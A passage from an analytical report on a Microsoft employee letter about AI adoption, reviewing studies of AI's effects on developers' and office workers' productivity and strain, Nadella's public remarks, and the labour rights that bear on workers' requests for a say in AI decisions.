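*Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how pressure can get in the way of learning. The researchers interviewed 54 developers at a large, unnamed software company, in pairs from the same team, with one who used GitHub Copilot often and one who seldom did. They selected the pairs from usage records for April and May 2025. Five of the nine researchers worked at Microsoft, so the company may again have been Microsoft.

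Many of the developers said that managers expected more from them because they had AI. Tighter deadlines left them less time to experiment, so they went back to the methods they already knew. The researchers call this the "productivity pressure paradox", because pressure to work faster keeps people from learning the skill that would make them faster. One developer was "already overburdened" and had little time to learn. Another sometimes received more than ten invitations a week to meetings about AI, from so many sources that they felt like attending none. Developers found it more useful than more courses when a colleague showed them how to do one of the team's usual tasks with Copilot.

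These interviews closely match the letter's complaints about training and pace, but 54 people are too few to show how widespread the problem was. The interviewees also used a simpler version of Copilot than programmers have now. Newer agents may need less careful prompting, although programmers still have to learn which results they can trust.

The figures from He and colleagues are more encouraging. On average, developers' output did not fall when they took up AI, and it continued to grow for at least nine months. The company therefore seems to have benefited fairly quickly from their learning. Developers may have spent some evenings practising, which a count of pull requests would not show.

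That company also withdrew a tool, Cursor, in February 2026, and output kept rising. Changing tools need not undo what people have learned. But most of the company's AI users had already moved to Claude Code before the withdrawal, whereas many of the Microsoft engineers who lost Claude Code had preferred it to the replacement. Their switch was probably harder, and nobody appears to have measured how it affected their work.

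### Hours and strain

Few studies measure working hours. At the company that told developers to double their output, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and developers were active on about one more day a month. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the additional output, so the developers did not reach the target mainly by working longer. Some apparently did work longer, though, and there is no sign that AI reduced their working time. These figures are based on code timestamps, which don't capture meetings and may include work that an agent finished while its user was away.

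An eight-month study of another US technology company, with about 200 workers, also found that AI made employees more productive but did not reduce their workload, according to Axios' *AI boosts productivity for workers but could hurt them long-term, study finds* (2026). The researchers warned that employers may come to expect the higher pace all the time, which could lead to burnout. Microsoft is about a thousand times larger and its teams differ greatly, so the study shows that this can happen there, but not how often it does.

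AI may also relieve strain. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, 68.6% of frequent AI users considered their workload manageable, compared with 55.3% of those who used AI less. Frequent users were also less likely to have lost interest in their work. This is the most direct evidence against the letter's account of workload, but the cause may run the other way, since people with manageable workloads have more time to try new tools. One participant also described a growing expectation to deliver more "simply because these tools are available".

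*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed the same people for six months. They continued to feel productive, but the share who said some aspect of their experience as developers had worsened rose from 14% to 27%. Participants said that reviewing AI output demands constant vigilance. Reading someone else's code is often more tiring than writing code, and an agent keeps producing more to review. Most participants did not report a worse experience, however, and without a comparison group the study cannot show that AI caused the decline.

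This pattern would help explain why 89% of surveyed developers find AI helpful while some of their colleagues at Microsoft call the work joyless. A tool can take over the part of the job a programmer enjoyed and leave the checking, so the programmer gets more done but likes the job less. Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that developers who only approve AI work may lose the knowledge they need to judge it. One participant feared missing more errors as that knowledge went stale.

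None of these studies separates the effects of AI from those of the other changes at Microsoft. An agent may reduce the hours per task while staff departures add enough tasks to outweigh the time saved, so a programmer can be working longer hours than a year ago even though AI has helped.

### Office work

Most evidence about office staff comes from studies of early versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes a large field experiment that Microsoft ran with firms in several industries. Workers with Copilot saved time. They replied to as many email conversations as colleagues without it, and somewhat faster, so the time saved did not come from ignoring messages. The faster replies may have been of lower quality, however.

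*A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot* (2025) is closer to the letter's complaints. Users found Copilot helpful for summarising meetings and drafting emails, but they often had to check and rewrite its output on more demanding work. The study concluded that Copilot shifted their effort more than it clearly reduced their workload. Its interviews explain how the time saved can be lost, but they don't measure how much.

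The average time saved across many kinds of job seems to have been small. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, reports an economists' estimate of 2.8% of working time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day and a little over an hour a week. An employee who spends an hour a week learning new AI features would use up almost all of that saving, and dealing with one badly written AI report from a colleague could use up the rest.

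The average time saved should be higher for Microsoft's office staff in late 2026, because they have newer tools than the employees in these studies, including agents such as Cowork. But agents also make checking harder. Automatic tests can catch many errors in an agent's code within minutes, while a finance employee who receives a forecast from an agent may have to trace the figures back to their sources by hand. The agent saves no time if that takes as long as preparing the forecast.

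## How has Microsoft answered, and what say do its workers have over AI?

Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. In two interviews within two weeks of the first press report, Nadella explained why he wants staff to work differently, but he was answering questions about the exit offer and competition in AI. Most Microsoft employees have no formal say in how the company uses AI at work. A few hundred unionised game testers do, and other US staff could seek a say by unionising too.

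### Statements that could pass for a reply

The signatories addressed the letter to their colleagues as well as to company leaders, according to Kerr. Management may therefore feel no duty to answer, and it would struggle to hold talks with people who don't give their names. It may also have responded internally.

Coleman came closest to addressing the same complaints in her June 2026 memo about the staff surveys. LatestLY's *Microsoft HR Chief Amy Coleman Promises Greater Transparency Amid Employee Concerns* quotes her as wanting an "ongoing, open conversation" about what it is like to work at Microsoft. She wrote this about five months before the press reported the letter, so it cannot be a reply, but it makes a month of public silence look worse. The survey is a better guide to staff opinion than a letter with an unknown number of signatures, but management chooses the survey's questions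 and decides which results staff see.

### Nadella's case for changing the work

At Davos in January 2026, Nadella said that large companies have an advantage in relationships, data and know-how, but that new firms can build their work around AI from the start. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that large firms will be "stuck" unless they find a new "production function", meaning a new way of turning labour and equipment into output.

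Microsoft had just had a bad experience of this kind. Gergely Orosz, a former Microsoft engineer who hosts the podcast *The Pragmatic Engineer*, asked Nadella why the company had no immediate answer to Claude Code in 2025, even though it owned GitHub Copilot and the code editor VS Code. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, summarises Nadella's reply. Copilot began by completing code as people typed. Cursor then built a strong agent, which Microsoft matched. But Anthropic's improved model made it practical to direct an agent by typing commands, and within about six months the traditional code editor "kind of faded away". Nadella advised people who build such products not to be "in love with what you built".

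A company that sells AI tools has good reasons to use them itself. Its staff can find faults before customers do and learn how a team must change for the tools to be worth their price.

The Claude Code episode supports only part of this argument. Nadella traced the setback to a rival's better model, and heavier use of Copilot inside Microsoft would hardly have prevented it. Engineers who were free to try rival tools might have given earlier warning. Employees are also useful testers only if they can say a tool is bad, and those who think a stock award depends on enthusiasm have a reason to keep quiet. But volunteers tend to like new tools, while many Copilot users at customers' offices did not choose it. Microsoft therefore learns something from its reluctant staff, provided they can speak freely.

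#### The Cowork team as a model

At the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference, on 18 November, Nadella gave the team of eleven developers behind Cowork as an example of the result he wants. "They build a software factory that builds the product," he said, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft CEO explains why the company offered 60,000 employees buyouts* (2026). He expected software engineering to thrive, but said that the engineer's job and the team's organisation would change. The problem for an established company, he said, was how quickly it could move its present staff into that arrangement and get the results it needs.

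Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the Microsoft AI division, has been less reassuring about jobs. He told the Financial Times that AI could automate most tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months, Vibes reports. Employees who hear both men's forecasts may reasonably wonder which one management is planning for.

The Cowork team is also an unusual one to copy because it built a new product, whereas many Microsoft programmers maintain old ones. The company that ordered its developers to double their output saw much smaller gains from AI in its older projects. Many of Microsoft's 223,000 employees work in sales, data centres or finance, where an agent's output is harder to test than code. The letter's workload complaint is about hours, and we can't tell from the team's size how many hours its eleven members work.

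*Microsoft's CEO imagines 20 million AI agents doing the work* (Abhijith, 2026) reports that Nadella described 20 million agents working alongside Microsoft's staff. That would be about 90 agents for each employee. If every agent needed five minutes of attention a day, each employee would spend seven and a half hours a day supervising them. The plan can only work if most agents need almost no supervision or if they check one another, and programmers already complain about how much they have to review.

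#### Leaving as a form of choice

Nadella told Orosz that he could not say every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" and was changing. He told anyone whose career had stalled in their current team that "you can vote with your feet". Arshad takes this to mean that people who don't want to work with AI are free to leave. In context, it could equally be advice to people who want to work with AI but whose team is slow to change. Constantin adds that many of the places Nadella had in mind for them to go were inside Microsoft. EconoTimes reports that he also wanted employees to develop skills they could use at Microsoft or elsewhere.

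When Orosz asked whether the exit offer was a prelude to layoffs, Nadella did not answer directly, according to Constantin. He said in both interviews that the offer was mostly meant to give staff "agency". At DealBook he linked it to AI, saying the change is hard and some employees will not want to make it. This seems to contradict the spokesperson who said in October that AI was not driving the buyouts. Both statements can be true if AI is changing jobs and the offer is for people who dislike the change, even where AI has not taken over anyone's work.

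The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguished between leaving an organisation (exit) and staying to change it (voice). The signatories are asking for voice, but Nadella is offering exit, which is available to fewer people than his remarks suggest. About 27% of employees are eligible for the October offer, and the 4,000 or so whom Microsoft moved to new roles in the year to July were less than 2% of the workforce. Contractors can use neither option. And if the most dissatisfied people leave, management hears fewer complaints even when nothing has improved for those who stay.

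### The request for a say

The signatories want Microsoft to involve employees in decisions about how it builds and uses AI. This could mean as little as telling a team about a new tool a few weeks ahead and taking questions. A stronger version would let the people who will use the tool test it first, and require management to answer their objections in writing. The strongest would give staff a veto.

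The middle kind of consultation could have helped when Microsoft moved engineers from Claude Code to Copilot CLI. The engineers could have tried Copilot CLI for two weeks and listed the tasks it handled badly, and management could have used that list to set the deadline. Microsoft could still have switched for the security reasons Jha gave.

Microsoft already consults some of its staff on how it builds AI. Vibes reports that, according to Microsoft, more than 80 employees helped shape its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for developing AI systems. That is roughly one employee in 2,800, and the company presumably chose them for their expertise. The standard mainly covers Microsoft's products, so it is unlikely to help a finance manager who thinks Copilot is the wrong tool for a forecast.

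Consultation through representatives would take fairly little staff time. If Microsoft had one representative for every 200 employees, and each spent a day a month on the task, the total would equal the time of about 53 full-time staff. Delay could be a much bigger drawback. Nadella said a market changed within about six months, and a three-month consultation would take half of that.

Managers could also object that employees have an interest in keeping tasks that AI could do, that many product plans are confidential, and that whoever is responsible for a product must be able to make decisions about it. These are serious objections to a veto, but weak ones to a short trial with a fixed end date, after which management still decides.

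US law limits Microsoft's ability to appoint a staff council on these issues. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate a group that deals with them on pay or working conditions, because Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. If Microsoft picked a committee's members and then discussed review criteria with it, the committee could be illegal. The company may still ask individual employees for suggestions.

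### The request to separate AI use from rewards and reprimands

To meet the other workplace demand, Microsoft would have to withdraw Liuson's instruction to her managers and tell all managers not to reduce a stock award because an employee is reluctant to try AI. Two employees who did equally good work would get the same reward, even if only one of them used Copilot.

The rule is hard to apply where directing agents is the whole job. A Cowork developer who refused to use agents would produce very little for a manager to assess. If Nadella reorganises more teams along those lines, the rule will protect fewer people, unless they also have a say in how management redesigns their jobs. A smaller uncertainty is whether the rule covers hackathon prizes and badges for finishing a course, which reward AI use, though nobody loses pay by ignoring them.

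Microsoft would lose some of its power to speed up adoption. It is unclear how much, because encouragement can work well without money. In the company's 2022 Copilot trial, two reminder emails increased sign-ups fivefold, though more than half of the developers had still not signed up. The tools have improved greatly since, and many engineers in Jha's division preferred Claude Code to the company's own product. Office staff may need more persuasion than engineers.

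Employers routinely decide which tools people use, so managers could fairly ask why AI should be different. Few people would say a programmer has the right to avoid the system where the team stores its code. Since 2024 Microsoft has also expected every employee to account for their security work in performance reviews. But security differs from AI use because an employee who skips a security step can endanger customers for years before anyone notices, so a manager cannot wait for the results. Most benefits of AI should show up in a person's work within months, and the manager can reward them then.

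Microsoft could give staff time to practise and lower their targets in the early months, when learning may slow them down. It could also require everyone to try a tool, as it can require them to attend a safety course, without grading their enthusiasm. Managers might benefit too. The executive who complained to colleagues about "AI slop", as Windows Central reported, might receive less of it if nobody thought visible AI use counted in their favour.

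This demand is easy to grant on paper but hard to enforce, since a manager can count reluctance to use AI against someone without formally reviewing their AI use. Employees would need written reasons for a reduced award and someone outside their team to appeal to. In the case The New York Times reported, a memo listed the reasons, so whoever heard an appeal could have set aside the one about AI and considered whether the rest justified the cut.

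### What workers already have

Some workers already have rights that bear on these demands, but the rights differ greatly in strength and in whom they cover.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's partnership with the AFL-CIO, December 2023 | Member unions of the federation, mostly outside Microsoft | Information about AI and a channel for workers' views on its development |
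| ZeniMax union contract, June 2025 | About 300 game testers in the US | Notice when AI may affect their work, and negotiations on request |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees of private US firms, except supervisors | Protection from punishment for joint complaints about working conditions |
| German law on works councils | Staff in Germany with an elected council | A share in decisions about software that can monitor them |

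The AFL-CIO is the largest union federation in the US, with around 60 unions and more than 12 million workers. ITPro's *Microsoft seeks to ward off potential union action over AI job risks* reports that Microsoft wanted an "open dialogue" about AI and called its partnership with the federation the first of its kind between a technology company and a labour organisation. A nurses' union could use the partnership to tell Microsoft how an AI product affects its members, but a Windows engineer who belongs to no union gets nothing directly from it.

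The partnership could still matter to the engineer because Microsoft also agreed to a neutrality framework, under which it would respect its employees' right to join unions in the federation. US employers often campaign hard against new unions, so the promise removes a large obstacle if Microsoft keeps it.

Testers at ZeniMax, a games company that Microsoft bought in 2021, organised with the Communications Workers of America and agreed terms on AI with the company in December 2023, well before they ratified a full contract. ZeniMax has to tell the union when AI may affect members' work and negotiate if the union asks, but it does not have to accept the union's proposals. This is still the closest that any arrangement at Microsoft comes to giving workers the say that the signatories want, and it covers only about one employee in 740.

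Other US employees could win the same right if a majority in a suitable group, such as one studio or engineering team, voted for a union, or if Microsoft recognised one. Microsoft would then have to bargain with them over pay and working conditions, which should include whether AI use affects a stock award. They could raise both workplace demands in the same negotiation. But well-paid software engineers in the US rarely form unions, and people who expect to change jobs within a few years may not think it's worth the effort.

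The signatories have some legal protection even without a union. The National Labor Relations Act allows employees to act together for "mutual aid or protection", and a joint letter about workload, training and pay criteria fits that description well. The letter's objections to military contracts and climate policy fit it less clearly. Microsoft may not dismiss or penalise covered employees for the protected part of the letter, but the law does not require it to answer them.

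Roughly 98,000 of Microsoft's employees work outside the US, where this law does not help them. It doesn't cover independent contractors either, though it does cover people who work for a vendor, as the vendor's employees. It also excludes supervisors, so the managers who have to apply an AI-use expectation in reviews, and who may know best how it works, have the least protection if they sign. Even a covered employee has only six months to file a charge, and a disputed case can take years. Given these limits, it is understandable that the signatories don't give their names.

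German employees have more influence over one narrow matter, the introduction of software that can monitor staff. An employer there first needs the works council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board. A council could therefore insist that individual usage figures be kept out of reviews. That would give German staff part of what the signatories want, although a manager could still judge someone's attitude without them.

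### The Amazon letter of November 2025

Amazon employees had published a similar letter a year earlier, through the group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice. More than 1,000 signed it, giving their job titles but not their names, and it gained over 2,000 supporters outside the company. They objected to a "warp-speed" approach to AI and, like the Microsoft group, combined complaints about work with others about climate and government contracts. One demand was for no AI without employee voices, which is close to the Microsoft signatories' heading about worker input.

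The Amazon employees were more specific. They proposed working groups that included non-managers and had real influence over AI goals in their part of the company and over any AI-related layoffs. A proposal like that is easier for a manager to cost and argue with than a general request for involvement.

Amazon's spokesperson replied, but mainly defended the company's record on clean energy. The company does not appear to have set up the working groups. In January 2026 it announced about 16,000 corporate job cuts, on top of 14,000 in October 2025. Press reports that October had already put the planned total at up to 30,000, so the letter probably did not influence the cuts.
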